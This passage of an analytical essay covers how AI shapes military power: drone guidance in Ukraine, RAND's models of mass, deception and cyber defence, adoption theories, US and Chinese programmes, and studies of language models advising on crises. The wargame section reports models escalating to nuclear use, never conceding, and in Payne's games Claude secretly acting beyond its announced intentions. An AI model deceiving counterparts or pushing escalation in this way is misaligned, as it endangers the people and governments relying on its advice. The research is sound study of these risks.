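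The software still has to recognise what the camera shows. Bondar puts its average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, with a maximum of 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Russian units change their camouflage and decoys, so developers must keep retraining the models on new footage. The computer runs off the drone's battery, so it can't run anything like the large models that lead the rankings. Even accurate drones need a supply of explosives to be useful.

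A country at war has an advantage in training military AI because it has combat footage to train on. It doesn't need a leading AI industry to do this. Ukrainian developers started with publicly available models and retrained them on combat data.

None of this amounts to a fully autonomous weapon, which would choose its own targets. Bondar says in Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine had not yet deployed "killer robots". The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes both sides as using limited machine learning for narrow tasks, such as locking on to a target or navigating without GPS.

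### Sensing, maintenance and supply

Armed forces collect far more video and satellite imagery than people can watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven to have algorithms identify objects in drone footage. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the same kind of software tags holiday photographs. The software saves analysts time, but it can only find what a camera has recorded, so states with many satellites and drones gain most.

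By 2023, the American armed forces were also using AI to improve equipment maintenance, according to Foreign Affairs (2023). In the earlier example of an air force with 200 fighters, better predictions of failures gave it 30 more usable aircraft. Such predictions need years of sensor records, and someone still has to make and deliver the spare parts. AI can also plan supply convoys more efficiently, but it can't produce the fuel they carry. These uses mainly help countries with large, complicated forces, above all the United States. There is much less public evidence for them than for drones, and it includes no measurement comparable to Bondar's hit rates.

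### Quantity against quality

Both sides in a war can use AI in most of these ways, so an improvement for one army doesn't show who would gain overall. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) approach this in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* by dividing warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They ask how AI would affect each contest if human brainpower were no longer scarce.

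A larger force can beat a better one. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* recounts an example in which one air force's 950 cheaper drones defeat another's 300 robotic fighters, even though each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone.

The reasoning comes from equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out around the time of the First World War. He assumed that everyone on one side can fire at everyone on the other. Numbers then count twice, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets:

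strength = quality × number²

300 fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The difference is 92,500, and its square root gives the number of surviving drones, about 304. The drone force loses about 646 aircraft by the time the last fighter is destroyed.

The researchers based the nine-to-one figure on Germany's Me 262 jet, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. They think it is about the largest advantage anyone could expect over a sophisticated rival. A threefold advantage in numbers cancels it, since three squared is nine.

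A larger force used to cost more overall. AI may change this, because a robotic aircraft needs no pilot training, ejection seat or life support. The researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a drone similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, the 950 drones cost about as much as 202 fighters. If both sides spent the same amount, each fighter would have to be 22 times as good as a drone for the two forces to be evenly matched.

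Better aircraft can still beat more numerous drones if the drones can't all fight at once. In a series of separate duels, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so matching 300 fighters would take 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much. The drones also need missiles, which cost the same whichever aircraft fires them.

Distance matters too, because small, cheap aircraft usually have a short range. In a war over Taiwan, China could launch them from its own coast, while the United States would have to bring them across the Pacific or operate from a few bases within reach of Chinese missiles. American aircraft would need longer range, which would make them larger and more expensive. Large numbers of cheap aircraft could therefore help China more than the United States, even if both countries had equally good AI.

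The RAND researchers suggest that a force could store robotic aircraft for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. This looks harder in light of Ukraine, where recognition software goes out of date when the enemy changes its camouflage. SCSP, a group that grew out of Eric Schmidt's commission on AI, recommends "a production mindset instead of a stockpiling mindset" in *Offset X Evolved* (2025). A compromise would be to store the airframes and keep updating the software, but a country at peace has little combat footage to update it with.

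### Hiding against finding

Better image recognition seems to favour the side that is searching, but AI could also make hiding easier. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* suggested deception as a promising use of AI as early as 2019. *The Illusion of Transparency* calls the transparency of today's battlefields "largely illusory". It traces expectations of transparency back to Giulio Douhet, an early theorist of air power, who predicted more than a century ago that aircraft would leave an army nowhere to hide.

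Heitzenrater and colleagues imagine "fog of war machines" that would plan deception continuously. Such a system could send out physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, and time troop movements for gaps between satellite passes. It could even reveal some real units to make the rest more confusing.

Suppose a country hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys. An enemy that can't tell them apart needs 200 missiles to destroy all the launchers. If the enemy's AI correctly identifies 90 percent of both launchers and decoys, the enemy fires at 18 launchers and 18 decoys, or two missiles for each launcher it destroys. If better decoys fool the AI half the time, the enemy fires at 18 launchers and 90 decoys, or six missiles for each launcher. The advantage depends on whose AI is improving faster and whether a decoy costs less than a missile.

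The researchers' theoretical argument for the hider is that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the problem grows. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because programs often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and a commander with a missile to fire doesn't need a perfect picture. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information that no sensor has collected. Bondar's evidence currently favours the finder, since she reports that AI detects decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. But she is describing short-range drones with a good view of a tank, and searching a whole province by satellite is much harder.

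Cheap decoys help a defender that can hide trucks in forests or tunnels much more than they help a country that depends on a few large airfields and aircraft carriers.

### Central against local command

The RAND researchers expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the objectives and local units decide how to reach them. AI could allow one headquarters to direct every unit, or each drone swarm to act by itself, but they expect neither extreme because information is scattered. A headquarters may know that enemy reserves are on their way, while a platoon can see that the bridge in front of it has collapsed. AI helps both make better use of what they know, but each still lacks the other's information.

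Fast, secure communications would weaken this argument, because the platoon's cameras could then show headquarters the bridge. But jamming makes the argument stronger, and in Ukraine it has already led forces to let drones control the last moments of an attack.

Armies that already trust junior officers would have less to change. Authoritarian governments may be reluctant to give local units that freedom, although Horowitz suggests that algorithms could appeal to them as a way to rely less on people they distrust. (AI advice to commanders and governments is a separate subject, which the next section covers.)

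### Cyber attack against defence

Armed forces use cyber operations to steal plans and to disable communications, power or air defences. These operations usually start with a flaw in the enemy's software. AI can do much of the slow work of finding flaws, which used to depend on a small number of highly skilled people. Defenders can use the same tools to find the flaws first.

Suppose an air-defence network has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender has not already fixed:

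usable flaws = 100 × attacker's share × (1 − defender's share)

| Share the attacker finds | Share the defender finds and fixes | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 25 |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 5 |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 10 |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 40 |

When both sides have equally good AI, improvements help the attacker at first and the defender later. A modest lead for either side matters more than these shared improvements. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so even five flaws could be enough for an attack to succeed.

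Heitzenrater and colleagues are fairly optimistic about defence, because AI could help programmers write code with fewer flaws. They also warn that an AI system that guards a network becomes a target, and an enemy that took control of it would have access to everything it protects. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews the research and deliberately leaves open whether AI will favour offence or defence. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) described this as one of the most important open questions about AI and security.

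In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, compared with an average of four months in general capabilities that year. The companies with the best models, and governments that work with them, therefore have about half a year to fix flaws before anyone with a downloaded model can find them. Armed forces may need longer, since many ships and missiles run old software and engineers have to test every change. Once an open model catches up, no company can monitor its users or cut them off, which helps small states and criminals most.

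The estimate doesn't measure the gap between the American and Chinese armed forces. Both may have models that nobody outside has tested.

### Horowitz on money and organisation

The four contests concern what AI could do for a force that uses it well. Which forces will manage that is the subject of Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity. In this theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise. A civilian market lowers the cost, because companies pay for much of the development. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a service sees as its main task, or threatens the status of the people who run it.

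Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, after two decades of work, the Chinese navy was only beginning to become competent at it. By contrast, railways, rifles and the telegraph were available all over Europe in the mid-19th century, and Prussia gained from them because it was the first to reorganise its army around them.

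Project Maven was relatively easy to adopt because watching drone video had never been a route to high command. Replacing fighters with swarms of drones is much harder for an air force whose leaders are fighter pilots. Horowitz gives the example of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The American armed forces declined to fund its production, which he attributes to bureaucratic resistance. A leading power can therefore fall behind in a technology it invented and could easily afford.

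If military AI stays close to commercial AI, he expects the gap between strong and weaker militaries to narrow, because others can copy the technology quickly. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, Israel and Singapore, would do well because they could replace scarce soldiers with machines. If the most useful military AI has no civilian equivalent or needs very expensive computing, he expects the United States and China to keep their lead for longer. A great power that failed to adopt it would also suffer more in that case.

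AI-guided drones in Ukraine fit the first scenario. The hardware was cheap, the models were public, and the drones didn't threaten the position of any powerful group of officers. Russia has been developing its own versions. Horowitz has since coined the term "precise mass" for cheap attack drones that are as accurate as cruise missiles once were. Coordinated swarms may still fit the second scenario, because companies have no commercial use for a swarm that can reorganise itself after an enemy shoots part of it down.

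### Ding and Dafoe on electricity

*Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021), applies an idea similar to Ding's theory of diffusion, described earlier, to armed forces. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes warfare over decades through many small improvements, and also raises the productivity of the factories that supply the army. They call this a "general-purpose military transformation". Under their "industrial dependency hypothesis", a military gains most if it can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. They disagree with the view that such technologies even out military power.

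Electricity is the test case for how AI might change military strength. Its main military effects came from searchlights, telephones, radio and systems that fired a ship's guns together, rather than the electric death rays that newspapers and inventors expected in the late 19th century. These technologies took a long time to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet began using radio in 1900, and Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy needed about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because captains did not want orders from shore to undermine their authority at sea. American factories were also slow to adopt electric motors, which supplied less than 5 percent of their power in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919.

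Britain's strong electrical industry helped its military gain more from electricity than Russia's did. Russia's military worked hard at electrification. It trained scientists, bought more electricity than any other Russian customer, and pioneered radio jamming in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when war cut off imports in 1914, its factories could not replace the foreign parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg that year, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them. The Germans captured 100,000 men in the battle. Britain's radio intelligence, by contrast, helped defeat Germany's submarines.

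Russia was also poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries in submarines, which were not a general-purpose technology. Russia came much closer to Britain there, which suggests that general backwardness does not fully explain its lag in electrical equipment. The comparison is imperfect because Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines, and war cut off those too. Ding and Dafoe also accept that one case can't prove a general theory.

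If AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. These effects will probably come more from communications, intelligence, logistics and cyber operations than from autonomous weapons. A large supply of ordinary engineers matters more than star researchers, as Ding also argues about the economy.

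Ukraine's drones count against this timetable, because they went from rare to widely used in about a year. Ding and Dafoe could answer that terminal guidance is a single application, like the electric mines in which Russia excelled before 1914, and that no army has yet changed all its branches. They also acknowledge some evidence that new technologies now spread faster. Ukraine's success fits their view of skills better, because the country had a large software industry before the war and adapted existing models without having to build a leading one.

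### American and Chinese programmes

The United States is trying to solve the organisational problem by creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, three months after ordering the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. Each of the armed services will set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

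*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Before that, it is to instruct the services on new careers in robotics. These instructions could matter most, because armed forces adopt innovations when experts in them can win promotion, according to research cited by Horowitz.

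A new combatant command needs approval from Congress. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress passes no law, so the command might start with less power than Hegseth wants. Congress must also approve the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare. Hegseth named the effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows beat a larger French army in armour, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

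Testing remains a problem despite the money and the new headquarters. According to a paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), AI could make up for many American weaknesses against China, but only if the Pentagon can predict what an algorithm will do in sensitive uses, which it can't yet do with confidence. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle one time in a hundred may be acceptable in a trench war, but the same error rate would be much more dangerous in a system that defends an aircraft carrier near civilian shipping.

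China calls its military AI programme "intelligentization". RAND (2026), which analysed Chinese military publications and statements up to mid-2025, describes it as a top priority of Xi Jinping and part of the goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Ding and Dafoe cite the China specialist Elsa Kania, who expects the Chinese military to keep looking for "assassin's mace" weapons, which target particular American strengths. By Ding and Dafoe's theory, this approach is a mistake, because AI's larger benefits would come from ordinary improvements across the whole force.

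China publishes no figure for military AI spending comparable to the American budget request. Its companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, so it should be able to mass-produce military ones more easily than the United States. But it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and it can't easily collect the kind of combat footage that keeps Ukrainian software up to date. The United States has more recent combat experience, but it hasn't fought an enemy with comparable drones and jamming either. Both countries depend partly on what they can learn from Ukraine and Russia.

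### Whether this is a revolution

Military historians use the term "revolution in military affairs" for changes as large as the arrival of the tank and the bomber. In *The "AI RMA"*, Daniels looks for four signs of one in the United States and China: new technology, new military systems, new ways of operating and changed organisations. He concludes that in the near term AI will probably help complete an older revolution, which combined long-range sensors with precise weapons, and is less likely to start a new one. Ukraine's drones fit that description because they find targets and hit them accurately, as American forces could in the 1990s, but at a tiny fraction of the price.

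But the price of weapons may matter more to the balance of power than their novelty. Precise weapons gave the United States an advantage over almost everyone when only it could afford them in large numbers. If AI makes them cheap, they could weaken that advantage without any new way of fighting.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is sceptical of the literature on military AI. It quotes ChatGPT's confident list of uses as a summary of that literature, most of which is speculation. The evidence has improved since then, but unevenly. There are now wartime hit rates for terminal guidance, but the case for swarms still relies heavily on Lanchester's equations, and nobody has built RAND's fog of war machine. War on the Rocks adds that military revolutions have often been less radical than their advocates expected.

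Heitzenrater and colleagues partly share this scepticism and expect a military to gain little if it simply adds AI to its existing way of fighting. But they argue that a rival might reorganise first, and they recommend that the American armed forces explore using AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. Deception and cyber resilience seem the safer investments, because they would be useful even if AI changed warfare only slowly. Replacing expensive aircraft with cheap drones is riskier, and its success depends on the drones' range and whether they can fight together.

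Experts have underestimated new technology as well as overestimated it. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, did as much as anyone to bring electricity into the US Navy. In 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". That year, Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

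## How AI advice changes military and national decisions

Software now helps people decide what a drone should attack. A decision-support system is software that gathers information, makes predictions or proposes options for a human decision-maker. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

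A state with better advice might beat a rival that has the same weapons, or avoid an accidental war. It might also act on a mistake in that advice before anyone notices.

### From sensor to decision

Suppose an army is tracking a convoy of trucks. Its software does five jobs before an officer decides anything, and each job can go wrong in a different way.

| Step | In the example | A typical error |
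|---|---|---|
| Collecting and combining data | Matching drone video, radar tracks and radio intercepts | Counting one convoy as two |
| Estimating | Judging that the trucks carry air-defence missiles | Mistaking a decoy for a launcher |
| Predicting | Expecting the convoy to cross a bridge by dawn | Missing that the enemy has seen the drone and changed its plans |
| Generating options | Destroying the bridge, jamming the radar or waiting | Leaving out the best choice |
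| Recommending | Ranking the bridge first | Ignoring that the commander needs the bridge next week |
| Human choice | Approving or refusing | Accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice |

If each step in a six-step chain is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 74 percent of the time. People can improve on this by catching earlier errors. For instance, an officer might see that a vehicle the system labelled a launcher is a milk lorry. But people can catch such errors only if the system shows them the picture as well as the recommendation.

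A short list of options can mislead even when the data are good. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) usually made language models choose from a fixed list of responses to a nuclear-policy problem. When the researchers repeated some questions with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. In all 14 arms-control cases, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, while the original list had only allowed them to cooperate or refuse. A leader who saw only the original list might never have considered a conditional offer.

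People can overrule a machine when it is right. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Psychologists call the rejection of good machine advice "algorithm aversion." The opposite error, "automation bias," is trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

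### Do people trust the machine too much?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both errors among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city dwellers in China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

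People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it. Few people knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public group in 9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also followed well-tested advisers almost twice as often as untested ones, while the public group hardly distinguished between them.

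The study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 percent of trials in both groups, much more than automation bias. That figure is probably inflated. The number of trials is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

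The result is still encouraging for armies, because it suggests that training may help. But the cadets were also better at recognising aircraft (77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent), and they could check the machine's advice by looking at the aircraft, whereas a general who reads that an enemy will attack on Thursday has nothing comparable to check. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

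People may check a system's advice less carefully as the system becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its operators catch four errors in five, so 2 percent of decisions go wrong. Then suppose an improved system is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its operators have relaxed and catch only one error in five. The software makes 80 percent fewer errors, but the rate of bad decisions falls only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent.

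### Where governments use it

AI advice is best established in targeting. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to bring information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems combine battlefield reports and make recommendations.

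Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If this explanation is right, the most important human choice came before any individual strike, when someone decided how high that level had to be.

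Like the United States and Russia, China is experimenting with decision-support systems in its command structure to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Outsiders know less about the Chinese systems, partly because China has fought no recent war in which to observe them.

Crisis decisions by national leaders are harder to observe in either country. By July 2023, the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict, and Hegseth's AI strategy, described earlier, extends to planning whole campaigns. Neither shows that a president has asked a model whether to go to war. But a model can influence that decision indirectly if an intelligence analyst uses it to summarise reports or a staff officer uses it to draft the options.

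Peacetime statecraft includes intelligence warning, negotiation, sanctions and trade policy. The US State Department has encouraged its staff to experiment with AI, and the Air Force gave its personnel a chatbot called NIPRGPT. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) describe many of the first uses as seemingly administrative, followed by analysis and planning. They screened almost 80,000 research papers and found 12 on how to evaluate AI for foreign policy. Governments conceal which tasks they give to AI, and the companies that supply it have commercial reasons to say little. Public information is therefore a poor basis for comparing American and Chinese use.

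Mistakes are also hardest to correct at this level. A gunner usually finds out quickly whether a shell hit, but a trade ministry may wait years to learn whether a tariff worked, and even then it can't know what would have happened without it.

### Language models in wargames

Few outsiders can watch AI systems advise leaders, so researchers have tested language models in invented crises. In an early example, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024) had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 turns. Each copy could choose from 27 actions, from a diplomatic visit to a nuclear strike. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

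All five models became more aggressive at the start, even when the scenario contained no conflict, and they kept building up their armed forces although disarming brought benefits in the game. Nuclear attacks were rare, making up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training launched them in about 7 percent of its actions.

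That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played presidential advisers in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and then an AI-enabled American weapon misfires and kills some of the militia. The models simulated whole teams playing the same game.

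GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. The models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more warlike, but two of them were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The models were poor at simulating arguments between advisers, whose discussions had oddly little disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

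These models are now old. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, tested seven models with a large questionnaire instead of games. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios and put real countries into them, which produced more than 66,000 questions. Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended force most readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained. The small Llama chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger version when a milder threat was also available.

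The advice also varied by country. When the models had to choose between using force and not using it, three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. If Washington and Beijing had both relied on one of those three models, it would have pushed Washington harder than Beijing towards using force.

The nuclear benchmark of August 2026, by many of the same researchers, produced different results. Eight American and Chinese models gave about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios. The United States now received the most restrained advice, with models choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use in about 10 percent of answers on escalation, compared with 31 percent for North Korea. The differences between countries may partly reflect their real policies, as the models often mentioned China's pledge not to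 use nuclear weapons first. The two benchmarks tested different models and asked different questions, so there is little reason to expect a bias found in one generation of models to persist in the next.

A model's country of origin also did not predict its advice. Of the eight models, GLM chose nuclear options most often (23 percent) and ERNIE least often (8 percent), and both are Chinese. Almost all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers.

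The models' inconsistency is more worrying than their average answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers set the models to answer with some randomness, as many chatbots do. A government could reduce the randomness to get the same answer every time, but that would only hide how close the model was to giving a different one.

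The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Most other studies used only English, so their results may be a poor guide to the advice a Chinese official would get in Chinese.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the most detailed simulation so far, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, including three in which a model played a copy of itself. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally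 the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme action it had chosen. No model ever used any of the game's eight options for concession, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

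The models differed in how they used deception. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which made it look reliable. When it escalated to nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six out of eight when there was one. On Payne's scale for scoring actions, nuclear alerts start at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of all-out nuclear attack at 850. GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But tests that used only the games without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look like a cautious adviser.

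Payne's simulated crises had two players, but a real crisis between the United States and China would also involve at least Taiwan and American allies. In the bargaining games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), adding players made war 5 to 30 percentage points more common with all four models tested.

### What a simulated crisis can show about a real one

The rules of Payne's game explain some of his results, because they gave a model trying to win good reason to escalate. The player who chose the more forceful action gained territory, so conceding meant losing territory. A large enough lead won the game, so a player could "win" after a nuclear exchange that no real government would call a victory. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again.

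However, the rules can't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently under them. Differences between models, and changes in one model's behavior when the wording or deadline changes, are better evidence than the overall rate of nuclear use. Neither Payne's study nor the nuclear benchmark included human players for comparison. There is no historical case to compare with either, since no great-power crisis has ended in nuclear use.

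Simulations also usually leave out the people a real system would advise. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that a realistic simulation has to specify whose views the leader hears and who makes the final decision. It cites an experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, then revised that judgement less when new information arrived. A hawkish model might worsen these tendencies in a group, or a model that kept raising the new information might reduce them. The wargames can't show which would happen, because the models in them decide alone.

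Rivera and colleagues accept that different instructions or training could have made their models more or less aggressive. This weakens the claim that language models are inherently aggressive, but it also means a government could make its AI adviser more aggressive, deliberately or through careless wording. Jensen and colleagues found that DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8 percentage points more often when they added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

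Simulated crises are therefore most useful as stress tests, not as a way to estimate the probability of war. A defence ministry can use deadlines, false reports and reworded questions to learn when a model's advice fails, even if the test conditions are harsher than any it expects to face.

### Would better predictions give a state an advantage?

Leaders might gain more from a system that predicts well than from one that recommends actions. Suppose a rival holds 50 large military exercises over ten years and one of them is cover for an invasion. Mobilising costs $2 billion each time, and being caught unprepared by the invasion costs $100 billion. Ignoring every exercise costs $100 billion over the decade, and so does mobilising for every one.

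A warning system that is right 90 percent of the time, both when an invasion is coming and when one isn't, cuts the expected cost to about $22 billion. At 99 percent, the expected cost falls to about $4 billion. Such a system would be worth more than many weapons. But because invasions are rare, five out of six warnings from the 90 percent system would be false alarms, as would a third of the warnings from the 99 percent system. A leader who took a warning from the 90 percent system to mean a 90 percent chance of invasion would greatly overestimate the risk. If the rival answered each mobilisation with one of its own, each false alarm would cost far more than $2 billion.

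A rival can learn what an AI forecasting system looks for. Unlike the weather, an army may then change its behavior because of the forecast. Pozniak and Sania point out that states also deliberately misrepresent what they want and what they will do, which makes the data a forecaster needs unreliable.

In Payne's games, the models predicted each other's moves fairly well in ordinary turns. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average on a 1,000-point scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the forecasts could fail badly when a deadline approached. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and repeatedly did less than it had threatened. Gemini treated GPT-5.2's threats as empty and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

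Average accuracy can mislead a government because most days are uneventful, and a system can score very well by predicting that tomorrow will resemble today. The predictions that would change the balance of power are about rare events, where there is little past data and an opponent is trying to surprise the forecaster. I expect AI forecasting to give a larger advantage in economic statecraft, where a ministry can predict shipping delays or grain prices hundreds of times a year and learn from its errors.

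### Fewer misjudgements or faster escalation

Good AI advice could make rivalry safer. Leaders who overrate their chances or misread a defensive move may start wars they would have avoided with better information. (A later section explains the bargaining theory behind this.) An AI system can compare more reports than a tired staff can, and it has no career reason to tell the president what he wants to hear. Whether its advice makes rivalry safer depends on the system being right about the other side and on leaders listening to it.

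Faster analysis could also help. Suppose a government has 12 hours to respond to a warning, and its staff need eight hours to work out what is happening. If AI does that work in one hour, the leader has 11 hours to think instead of four. But if she uses the extra time to strike first, her rival has less time to respond and will want a faster system too. Scharre's "arms race in speed" could begin this way even if neither side lets a machine decide. Payne's results suggest that time pressure may also change the advice AI gives.

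Public evidence that AI speeds up military decisions is currently stronger than evidence that it improves them. Accounts of Maven in the Iran war describe how quickly information reached commanders, but Kahn and colleagues give no figure for how often Maven's recommendations were right. Commanders can act faster as soon as they have the software, but it may take years to learn whether they also make better decisions, so the danger of faster escalation probably comes first.

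Analysts who rely on the same AI model can also share its blind spots. If three independent analysts are each wrong 10 percent of the time, all three are wrong only once in a thousand cases. If they all use the same model, they may all be wrong once in ten. The foreign ministry, the defence ministry and an ally could send the president three reports that seem to confirm one another but repeat the same error. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers and related models could cause such correlated failures, and that secrecy makes it hard to see how far governments depend on the same few systems.

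A rival could exploit this. An intelligence service could often get access to the model its opponent uses and test deceptions on it until one worked. Buying models from several companies would help, but less than it seems if the models learned from much the same text. Keeping some analysts who work without AI would be a better safeguard, though it would give up some of the staff savings that made the system attractive.

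Some Chinese scholars also think AI could cause conflicts to escalate, according to an article by Sam Bresnick cited in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). This shared concern gives the US and Chinese governments something to negotiate about.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

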